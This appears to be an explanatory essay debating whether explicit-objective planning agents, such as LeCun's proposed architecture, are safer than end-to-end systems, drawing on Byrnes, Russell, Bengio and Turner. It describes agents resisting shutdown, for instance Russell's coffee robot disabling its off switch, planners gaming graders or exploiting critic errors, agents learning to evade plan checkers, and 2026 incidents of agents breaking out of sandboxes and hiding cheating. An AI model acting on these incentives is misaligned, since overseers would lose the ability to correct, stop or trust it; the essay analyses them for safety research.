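# Does an explicit objective make an AI agent safer or a more dangerous optimizer?

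## How an agent with an explicit objective chooses its actions

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of some result. For example, it might control a robot that fetches boxes, or book a trip for someone without asking at each step. Building an agent requires an objective, a standard that ranks some outcomes above others. Some builders make the objective a separate component, a goal or formula that the running program reads whenever it plans and that a person can open and edit. This is called an explicit objective. Other builders use the objective only during training, to shape a large network that turns observations into actions, and the finished network contains no separate copy of it.

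Control engineers have planned toward explicit objectives since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control, using models of the machine that they mostly wrote by hand. Neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters, numbers adjusted during training) can now learn such a model from data, so the method can be used in settings where nobody could write the equations. The best-known advocate of this kind of planning is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that LeCun had left Meta to build agents' predictive models at a startup, AMI.

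### The planning loop

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that plans its movements to match a goal photograph. A person supplies the photograph, which shows the finished scene, such as the gripper at a certain spot or an object in its new place. An encoder, a learned network that turns pictures into long lists of numbers, converts both the photograph and the camera's current view. The planner then draws candidate sequences of movements at random. For each candidate, a world model (a learned predictor of what state follows from a given state and action) predicts the list of numbers for the camera's view after those movements. The planner tries to minimize the distance between this predicted list and the photograph's. It keeps the candidates with the smallest distances, draws new ones close to them, repeats this for several rounds and settles on the average. The arm carries out only the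 first movement, and the planner then searches again from a new camera image, so that a bad prediction can be corrected before the arm has gone far.

The world model had about 300 million parameters and learned from under 62 hours of video of the same type of arm, with no labels for tasks or success. The researchers ran it unchanged in two labs that do not appear in the video, and in three reaching tests it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the goal. They gave the arm a different task by changing the goal photograph. To have it pick up an object and put it elsewhere, they supplied three photographs in a row, and the planner moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Here too, the designers restricted the planner's search, capping every candidate movement at about 13 centimetres because the training video held few large movements for the model to learn from.

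The general rule fits on a line. Let $s_0$ be the present state, $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ a candidate sequence of $H$ actions, and $f$ the world model, so that $\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t)$ is the predicted next state, starting from $\hat s_0 = s_0$. Let $C$ be the cost of a state, and $V$ the critic, a learned estimate of the cost still to come after the planner stops looking ahead. The planner looks for

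$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat s_t) + V(\hat s_H) \right]$$

which is the sequence of actions with the smallest predicted cost, counting what the critic expects afterwards. The critic is there because search is expensive and the planner can look only $H$ steps ahead. A chess player does something similar who calculates four moves and then judges the resulting position by feel. (The robot arm manages without a critic. Its cost is the distance to the goal at the end of the sequence and nothing else.)

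The details of this rule vary. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) states it as a reward to maximize, which is a cost with the sign flipped, and discounts later steps so that they count for less. LeCun adds the critic's estimate at every predicted step instead of once at the end.

Training produces the world model and the critic, while the search procedure is ordinary code. People specify the objective through the cost function, but how much of it they write themselves varies more than the word "explicit" suggests. With the robot arm, people choose the photograph and the distance formula, but the learned encoder determines which scenes count as close. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a similar cost. The encoder describes an image as 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each, and the cost averages the squared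 differences from the goal over all of them, so a patch of bare table is weighted the same as the patch that shows the object. Evers and colleagues go further and train a network to predict the reward itself. In each of these systems the objective is still a separate part of the program that developers can swap, whether it is a short formula or a large set of learned numbers.

### LeCun's architecture

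LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a complete agent designed around this loop. LeCun expected the agent to take many years to build, but its design is laid out more fully than those of the working systems above, and people often discuss it when they argue about the safety of planning agents.

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model predicts how that state would change under a given sequence of actions. The actor proposes sequences, revises them to lower the predicted cost, and sends the first action or first few actions to the motors. A short-term memory stores states and their costs.

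The cost module has two halves. One is the intrinsic cost, a set of formulas that designers write and that training never alters. LeCun's examples for a robot include overloads, dangerous heat and a low battery, along with drives to stand up and walk, to explore, and to find human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The other half is the trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost that lies ahead. It learns from the memory: it retrieves a past state, looks up the intrinsic cost that the agent met some time afterwards, and adjusts its prediction toward that figure. The total for a state $s$ is

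$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

where the $IC_i$ are the hand-written terms and the $TC_j$ the learned ones.

The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ come from the configurator, which prepares the other modules for each task and can weight some costs more heavily while the task lasts. LeCun wants its influence on the intrinsic cost kept simple, since an elaborate scheme could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. Those drives include the guardrails, which are cost terms or hard constraints meant to rule out harmful plans. LeCun doesn't specify how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post that summarizes the design, fairly criticizes the module as a placeholder for whatever the design has not settled. This gap matters because the post also identifies the configurator as the only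 route by which people could change what the agent pursues.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) described an agent with a task objective that measures how far it is from its goal. Guardrail objectives stay fixed, and the planner applies them to every predicted state, including the last. LeCun claims that agents of this kind are controllable and safe by design.

Planning is slow, though, and LeCun's agent does not always plan. The actor also contains a policy, a learned network that outputs actions without searching. Designers train it to copy the planner's results, so that a skill that once required a search becomes a reflex. LeCun calls acting by reflex Mode-1 and planning Mode-2. In Mode-1, the cost module still records how well things are going but does not help choose the action.

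### Agents with no objective to read

An end-to-end agent is, roughly, that policy on its own, a single trained network with no separate objective component at run time. Its developers used an objective during training, scoring the network's outputs against it and adjusting the parameters to improve the scores. But Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the network's behavior no longer depends on that objective once training ends. Deleting the training objective at that point would not change how the agent behaves, whereas a planner without its cost function would have nothing to minimize.

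*V-JEPA 2* compares its arm with an agent without an explicit objective, a version of a network named Octo that the researchers trained to imitate recorded movements. Octo also receives a goal photograph, so in a sense people can tell it what to do. But the photograph is just another input, and nothing in the program computes how far a plan would fall short of it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are similar. Anyone can read the instructions in a prompt, but no separate part of the program scores possible replies against them. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that a pure language model does no search, though he acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. Such a system looks much like a simple planner with a learned objective.

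### One number in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot has to move a load of glassware, and its cost is the time taken in minutes plus $w$ times the expected number of breakages. The weight $w$ is the number of extra minutes the owner would accept to avoid one breakage. The world model predicts the time and breakages for three plans, and the robot calculates the cost of each and chooses the lowest.

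| Plan | Minutes | Expected breakages | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 5 | Cost at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 104 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With $w = 1$ the robot takes plan A, with $w = 5$ plan B, and with $w = 100$ plan C. Plans A and B tie when $4 + w = 6 + 0.1w$, at $w \approx 2.2$, and B and C tie when $6 + 0.1w = 9$, at $w = 30$. An owner who is unsure whether a broken glass is worth 5 minutes or 20 doesn't need to decide, because the robot takes plan B either way.

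These changes require no retraining, because the world model and the search are the same in every column. An end-to-end robot has no such number. How careful it is depends on the whole network, so an owner who wanted a more careful robot would have to collect new examples or alter the training reward, train it again, and then test whether it had become more careful.

The example assumes that the predicted breakages are accurate, which they may not be. If the world model predicted 0.1 breakages for plan A when the truth was 1, then at $w = 5$ the robot would calculate a cost of 4.5, choose plan A, and incur a cost of 9. A plan that the model predicts will succeed but that fails in practice is called an adversarial plan. Search tends to find such plans because it looks for low predicted cost, and Evers and colleagues designed much of their method to keep their planner from exploiting these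 errors. The formula is also incomplete because it counts only minutes and breakages. A worker who steps into the aisle adds nothing to the cost unless the robot slows down or drops something.

### Three ideas in the dispute

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used in place of a goal stops tracking the goal when someone optimizes the measure hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart and illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. In the warehouse, if the owner counts breakages from damage reports, a plan that leaves broken glass where nobody will look scores as well as one that breaks nothing.

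Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. A robot can't move glassware while it is off, so a planner that could foresee being switched off, and had some way to prevent it, might calculate a lower predicted cost for preventing it, even though its objective had no term for survival.

Learned optimization occurs when a trained network searches for ways to meet some objective, though no one built that search in. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to work in training, which may differ from the one the programmers specified. If one of a planner's learned parts became a mesa-optimizer, the readable cost function would no longer be the only objective guiding the agent's actions.

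Supporters of explicit objectives say they let people see, check and change what an agent is for. Critics reply that a program that searches for the best way to satisfy a formula is exactly what the classic arguments about AI risk describe. Others would keep the explicit objective but limit how hard the agent optimizes it. These groups disagree about whether optimizing an explicit objective harder makes the results worse, whether such an objective leads to more pursuit of power and self-preservation, whether it controls an agent with many learned parts, and whether people can read and correct it in practice.

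## The view that an explicit objective makes an agent safer

Supporters of explicit objectives complain that nobody can identify the part of an end-to-end agent's program that holds its goal. LeCun draws the strongest conclusion from this, that a planner with the right cost function cannot misbehave. Others make weaker claims that are easier to defend. They think people could inspect a planner's plans, replace its goal with a better one, or write the goal in ordinary English.

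### Guardrails inside the cost

LeCun described this idea before his 2022 architecture. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) proposes an objective that would drive a system to do what people want. Some parts of the objective would be hardwired and immutable, and others would be trainable.

A planner chooses between plans only by their predicted costs, so a guardrail in the cost affects every decision it makes by planning. Fine-tuning, the extra training that companies use to discourage harmful answers from language models, does not ensure this. It changes the network's behavior on the examples the company included, and people have to hope that the change carries over to other cases. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that systems should be safe by design and not by fine-tuning.

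Designers can write a guardrail as one more cost term or as a hard constraint, and the choice matters. With a hard constraint the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat s_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for } t = 1,\dots,H$$

where $g$ is a formula that comes out positive for any state people want to rule out. In the warehouse, breakages entered the cost with a weight $w$, and at $w = 1$ the robot accepted a broken glass to save a few minutes. Suppose the owner instead forbids any plan with more than 0.05 expected breakages. Plans A and B drop out however much time they save, and the robot takes plan C. If no plan had met the limit, the robot would have had to stop and do nothing.

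LeCun is right that this much holds by construction. But the constraint applies to predicted states. If the world model put plan B's breakages at 0.02 when the truth was 0.1, plan B would pass, and the robot would exceed the owner's limit without violating its constraint. The constraint also covers only what $g$ measures, which depends on whoever writes $g$.

### The exchange with Bengio

LeCun restated the argument in February 2026, in a dispute with Yoshua Bengio. By LeCun's account, Bengio had told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective (the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces his reply). He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives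 and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that designers should instead build systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

LeCun has given several reasons for the charge against language models. In his conversation with Manyika, he says developers fine-tune for common questions, but there is a long tail of unusual prompts, and a user whose question resembles nothing in the training set gets nonsense. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos, reports his conclusion that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave. He contrasts this with guardrails that operate while a system is choosing its output. In the Harvard slides, he calculates that if each token (a word or piece of a word) has probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens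 has a $(1-e)^n$ chance of being correct. With $e = 0.01$, that is about 37% at 100 tokens and under 1% at 500.

The calculation is the weakest of these reasons because it treats every mistake as fatal and assumes the model can't notice one and go back. If it were right, such a model should do worst in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. But 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun exempted mathematics and software development when he described current AI as replaying existing human knowledge at an event in Seoul in October 2026. He also said there that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, which contradicts the claim in the Harvard slides that the models are uncontrollable. The long-tail argument still holds, but it supports only the claim that fine-tuning offers no guarantee.

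Bengio's objection is also narrower than the position LeCun attacked. It concerns goals that are implicit and uncontrolled, not goals as such. In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traced such goals to the way companies train language models. Developers first train a model to imitate text whose writers were pursuing goals of their own, and the imitation brings some of those goals along. They then train it by trial and error, partly by rewarding whatever human raters approve of, without spelling out which behaviours those are. Raters can fall for flattery or miss a scheme. The finished system goes on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. (Bengio's own remedy, he told 80,000 Hours, is to change the training objective so that the system is honest.)

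LeCun and Bengio both think that agents built on language models are unsafe, LeCun because he thinks they have no objectives and Bengio because he thinks they have objectives that nobody wrote down. The disagreement affects the remedy. If training leaves goals in a network, giving an explicit objective to a planner made partly of trained networks does not obviously remove them.

Bengio and LeCun disagree about the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio writes that agents that year coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to confine a program.

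This defence weakens LeCun's case for explicit objectives. If the agents did what people asked, then the harm came from whatever the request and the sandbox failed to rule out, and a cost function can leave things out as easily as a request can. An explicit cost function does give people a place to add the missing rule once someone has thought of it.

### What would go into the cost

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, wrote the most thorough reply to LeCun's safety claims, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts LeCun's architecture for the sake of argument and asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost, the hand-written half of the cost module. LeCun's paper lists possible drives in a few phrases and gives no code. Byrnes argues that an agent with those drives would probably be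 neither controllable nor kind.

Some of the drives work directly against human control. Hunger, for example, is a cost term that rises as the battery runs down. If the planner can predict that people might decline to recharge the agent, then persuading them or securing its own charger will have a lower predicted cost than leaving the decision to them. Pain has the same effect if people might damage the agent or fail to protect it, and so does curiosity if people might run out of new things for it to explore.

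Byrnes considers two solutions. Designers could delete the three terms, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive to gain control. People could instead treat the agent well. This works with human employees because they also have motives such as friendship and respect for norms, but a sociopath who is treated kindly will cooperate only while it serves their interests. Designers would therefore have to build these social motives into the agent.

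LeCun lists social drives such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant, so Byrnes tries to build them. Human raters watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict these scores. The designers combine the scores into one number, with pain counting against the rest, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

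Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drip running. The frozen network might well score this scene highest for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes's complaint is that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though Byrnes does not claim that it would.

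The problem extends beyond this example, because the scoring network has to score scenes that no rater ever saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that the agent has never tried. Networks make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and a planner searching for low-cost plans will find strange ones whose cost has been underestimated. Byrnes imagines an agent whose score rises when it watches films of happy people. It begins to edit films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score further. Anyone who wants to switch the film off then becomes an obstacle to keeping the agent's cost low.

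Byrnes thinks a penalty on unfamiliar plans might help, but the simple versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, which was the reason for building it. He concludes that nobody can yet write down an intrinsic cost, and the training to go with it, that gives strong reason to expect an agent that can do science at a human level and also either stays under control or cares about people.

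One reader correctly pointed out that in LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is computed from the agent's internal description of the world, not from raw video. Byrnes replied that this description changes as the perception module and world model learn, while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed, so a formula that identified human pain last month may identify something else today.

Another reader suggested training a network to predict what a typical human would feel. Byrnes answered that the version in the post already included labelled examples of human feelings, and that the hard part comes afterwards. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply, proposes changes to the architecture, but it treats plans that exploit errors in the critic as a problem unsolved even among humans, who also talk themselves into strange, clever-looking schemes.

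Some people object that nobody knows how to do this, and LeCun replies that engineers will learn by doing it. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, he compares AI safety to the long effort that made jetliners reliable. He says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but won't wipe out humanity, and that the argument is premature until somebody has a half-credible design. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports the same comparison from a later talk.

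This answer works well for the warehouse robot, because when the robot breaks a glass, the owner sees it and changes $w$. It works less well for the agents Byrnes has in mind, which could lower their predicted cost by preventing the correction. Engineers made jetliners safe by studying crashes, but these agents could have a reason to hide the evidence of their failures.

In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun also argued that AI systems become dangerous only when they are autonomous, and that language models cannot plan well enough to be autonomous, The Decoder reported. That argument is harder to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face. He also compared hard-coded guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans. Byrnes had already used humans to make the opposite point, since they have both kind and selfish drives and do not always act on the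 kind ones.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

An explicit planner might still be safer even if nobody can write a good cost function for it, because it has to predict the results of its actions before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* proposes a separate check that uses these predictions. Once the planner has chosen a sequence of actions, and before it takes the first one, the check examines the state that the world model predicts after each action and blocks the plan if any of those states is catastrophic. An end-to-end agent doesn't produce a list of predicted states, so someone would have to infer what it was about to do from the activity inside its network, which may not represent a plan at all.

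In the comments, the post's author gave another reason for preferring a planner, which is that its actions have a clear causal explanation. It took an action because it predicted that a particular low-cost state would follow. With an end-to-end agent, people see the action and have to guess why the agent took it.

The main objection is that a predicted state is a list of numbers, which people can't read as they would a sentence or a picture. One commenter called the agent "a big old pile of vectors" and doubted that dividing it into modules made the vectors any easier to understand. The encoder described earlier produces 327,680 numbers for a single image. To tell whether they represent a catastrophe, a checker needs either another learned network, with errors of its own, or a much better understanding of the encoder. Byrnes took a middle position in the same thread, saying that reading such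 a system looks extraordinarily hard but reading the other kinds looks harder. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can read real planners' predictions.

The architecture also limits what a checker can catch. In Mode-1, LeCun's agent acts by reflex, without planning, so there is no plan to check. LeCun also wants the world model to work at several levels, and the higher levels predict further ahead because they leave out detail, as LeCun and Manyika discuss. A checker looking for harm a month away would have only the coarsest predictions to examine. And if the world model fails to predict a catastrophe, even a checker that reads the plan correctly will miss it.

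The forum post concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them. If developers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own, and the separation that made the plan readable would disappear. Checking also costs money. The post borrows a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) costs ten times as much. It concludes that safety would depend largely on how much power operators give the agent, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they check.

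That is far from LeCun's claim. According to the post, people using this architecture might even have to stop trying to give the agent the right goals and rely instead on simulations and a supervising process that switches the agent off when a plan looks suspicious. This seems the more realistic argument for a readable planner, because it requires only a checker that the planner can't fool, rather than a perfect cost function.

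### Replacing the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts with a trained network that has no separate goal component. He assumes that the network has learned concepts close to the ones people use, and that it contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as an input and looks for ways to reach it. Given good enough tools for reading the network, engineers would find the concept they want the system to pursue, find the search process, and set that concept as the search's goal. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

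The plan is appealing because developers would set the agent's objective by hand, which would eliminate mesa-optimizers that pursue the wrong one. Developers would still have to choose a good objective. Wentworth acknowledges that with a superintelligence, a slightly wrong choice could be irrecoverable, and regards the plan as a baseline for moderately intelligent systems.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about will contain such a search. Shah argued that it is a very specific claim to say intelligence works this way, and that there is little evidence for it. A network limited to $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever process proposed those candidates, and retargeting the final choice would not change that process.

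Wentworth replied that general methods can produce the shortcuts, so search need not mean trying everything. Someone solving a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which way to go. This method works for any exit, so it remains useful when the goal changes. He also gave the example of a colleague who had recently had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad by Christmas, all without being retrained between tasks. Shah came to accept that a network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

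Another commenter made the point more specific with the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would work for any objective, but the shortcuts that make it strong all serve winning. Somebody who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to discard most of those shortcuts and learn new ones.

Shah's doubt about whether the search exists doesn't apply to an agent with an explicit objective, because people built its search and know where the goal goes. The worry about shortcuts still applies, because the critic learned its estimates under a particular cost. If people replace the cost $C$ without retraining the critic, the planner pursues the new goal for the next $H$ steps and then steers toward states that were promising under the old goal. The policy has the same defect, since it learned to propose plans that suited the old cost. The robot arm needed only a new photograph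 to change tasks, but it had no critic. Agents that have to look further ahead usually need one, so people can replace their goals in principle, but the change is only partly effective until somebody retrains the parts that learned under the old goal.

### Goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a different kind of explicit objective. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and current plan as ordinary text, and repeatedly calls a language model to update that text and choose the next action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in three respects, language agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. People can state the goal in English instead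 of reducing it to a reward formula that may miss something. The agent reads the goal while it runs instead of inferring it from training rewards that may have fitted several goals equally well. Anyone can open the files and see what the agent is trying to do and how.

This partly answers Byrnes's challenge. Nobody can write code that identifies human suffering, but a person can tell a language model not to cause any, and the model will interpret the instruction fairly well. A reader of Byrnes's post similarly suggested that GPT-4 had already learned some human moral reasoning from text. Byrnes replied that GPT-4 is a different sort of system from LeCun's planner, and that no known method turns human writing into a cost function that encodes human values.

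Critics of language agents object that the written goal is only an input, like the instructions in any prompt, and the agent does whatever its network produces after reading it. According to the summary of the Davos interview in Stellar Moments, LeCun, one of these critics, called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster" because a system that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot plan them.

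Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reasonably reply that the files affect what the agent does, because each call to the model reads the plan that the last call wrote. How reliably a change to the text changes the agent's behavior depends on the network, and here their argument is dated. In 2023 they could treat language agents and reinforcement learners as separate kinds of system. Bengio describes agents that are both, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning to use software tools and finish tasks. If that training leaves goals in the network, those goals act alongside the written one, and nobody will find them by reading the files. Bengio's examples include agents that escaped confinement to cheat on tasks people had assigned them, and tried to avoid detection.

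## The view that it makes a more dangerous optimizer

Critics can accept that a planner's objective is readable and still think a planner is the wrong thing to build. They worry that the better a planner searches, the more likely it is to find actions that the objective's author never considered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun publicly in 2019, and it has since become more precise.

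### The coffee robot

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* claiming that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and a long argument followed in the comments. The Next Web (2019) reported on the argument in October, and Ben Pace copied the thread into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

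Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the agent off.

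Let the coffee be worth 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the human switches the agent off on the way. An agent that goes straight for the coffee earns $1-p$ on average, and an agent that presses the button first earns 1. The model includes no hatred or survival instinct. The agent's objective is also very easy to read, but reading it alone would not reveal the incentive to press the button, which comes from the objective and the surroundings together.

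Zador objected that attacking people is risky because other people retaliate. If pressing the button leads someone to stop the robot with probability $q$, the robot gains by pressing only when $p$ is greater than $q$. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem's premises. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell said that was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

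Russell's example proves that a harmless-looking objective can reward disabling a person, but it can't show how often real objectives do so. In a review of the exchange, the alignment researcher Alex Turner complains that nobody in the thread noticed this. Turner thinks they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, a question on which Turner and colleagues published theorems in 2021.

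LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them bad objectives.

One objection was that the robot's interest in staying on ends when the coffee arrives, and anyone can then switch it off. That is true of a single cup of coffee, but it doesn't help during the trip, which is the period Russell was describing, and many useful jobs never finish. Elliot Olds, whose comment had prompted Russell's, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market.

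LeCun also said that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective, as car makers add brakes. A large enough penalty for pressing the button would fix Russell's toy model, because with a penalty of $c$ the robot presses only if $p$ is greater than $c$. But the robot might then lock the door instead, which would need its own penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write down one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell the product before anyone finished the list. The comparison with brakes holds only if designers already know what they need to stop, and Byrnes later called writing a trustworthy intrinsic cost an open problem.

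LeCun's main reply was that people can correct a bad objective. Societies do this with laws and education, and he expected it to be easier with machines because engineers can edit the objective directly. He pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this example supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. LeCun found the example unremarkable, since the company had dealt with the bad side effects when they appeared.

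Neither of them asked whether a more capable system would allow the correction. Facebook's ranking software didn't plan for its own future, but a capable planner might achieve its objective better by preventing an edit than by allowing one. Bengio came close to this question when he warned that more powerful systems can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves little time to react.

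LeCun's last defences would apply whatever the AI's objective. He said that machines are vulnerable to physical attack, and that a machine built only to neutralize a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Bengio answered that armed defenders could have flawed objectives of their own. LeCun compared the defenders to police with authority over AI systems but not over people. Such a defender would still be an optimizer, and someone would have to get its objective right.

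Near the end of the thread, LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said developers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. He added that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that was driven by an objective and invented new strategies for achieving it in the real world.

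In 2019 Yann LeCun gave AI systems' lack of a run-time objective as a reason not to worry about them. In 2022 he proposed an architecture that has one, and by 2026 he was giving the lack of one as the reason language models are unsafe. He can hold both positions if he thinks the older systems were safe because they were weak. But the 2019 reassurance doesn't apply to his own architecture, which is the kind of machine he had told Stuart Russell nobody knew how to build.

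Russell objected to fixed objectives that the machine treats as certain, not to stating objectives openly. He named corporations that maximize profit as another example of this mistake. Bengio suggested that part of the disagreement was about tolerance for risk, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem while Russell, given the stakes, was not.

### A cost that cannot fall below zero

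LeCun has also argued that minimizing a cost is inherently safer than maximizing a reward. A cost function has a lower bound at zero, he wrote in a tweet, so minimizing it can't run away without limit unless the designer is really stupid. *We only design machines that minimize costs*, a forum post that reproduces the tweet, replies that switching from maximizing to minimizing changes little. Good outcomes usually involve trade-offs or limited resources that keep the planner from reaching zero. While some cost remains, the planner still has reason to do whatever lowers it, which can include acquiring resources and staying switched on.

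For example, even the warehouse robot's best plan has some cost, because moving the glass always takes some minutes. The coffee robot's cost is 0 if the coffee arrives and 1 if it doesn't, so its predicted cost is the probability of failure. Because a planner compares predicted costs, the robot would choose a plan with a 0.1% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance, and it might get that improvement by making sure nobody can reach its off switch.

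The floor does help in one respect. An agent with no limit on its reward might accept a 1% chance of turning the whole earth into whatever it collects, because that reward would outweigh everything else. The coffee robot cannot earn such a reward. If it already expects to succeed 99% of the time, a plan to take over the building that works 1% of the time would raise its predicted cost from 0.01 to 0.99. The robot therefore has reason to avoid ambitious, risky plans, but it still has reason to take easy, reliable precautions against interference.

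### Searching for a high score

In 2022 Turner criticized a design that many proposals for safe AI share, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. For example, people who want diamonds might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor whose only aim is to find plans that score well. Turner called this grader optimization and thought it hopeless for very capable agents. The actor aims for high scores rather than diamonds, so a plan that fooled the grader and produced no diamonds would serve it just as well as a real diamond factory.

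LeCun's architecture has the same two parts, with the cost module as the grader.

Turner's argument applies even if the agent never tampers with its grader. The grader could be a formula inside the agent that estimates how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. The formula overrates some plans, and the more plans the actor compares, the likelier it is that the winner ranks first because of such a mistake. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

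Turner illustrated this with a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner called the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they put her son near the man. He starts spending a little less time working and a little more in the gym. When he is much cleverer, he writes out her method of judging as a program and searches it for weaknesses. He finds that if he draws certain runes on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the program gives a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the runes, because drawing them isn't hard work.

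Turner thought that an agent optimizing a grader's opinion of whether it had picked five flowers would have the same incentive to find the runes, so the trouble had little to do with how complicated human values are. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter. He also thought it wasteful for one part of such an agent to invent tricks while another part tries to catch them.

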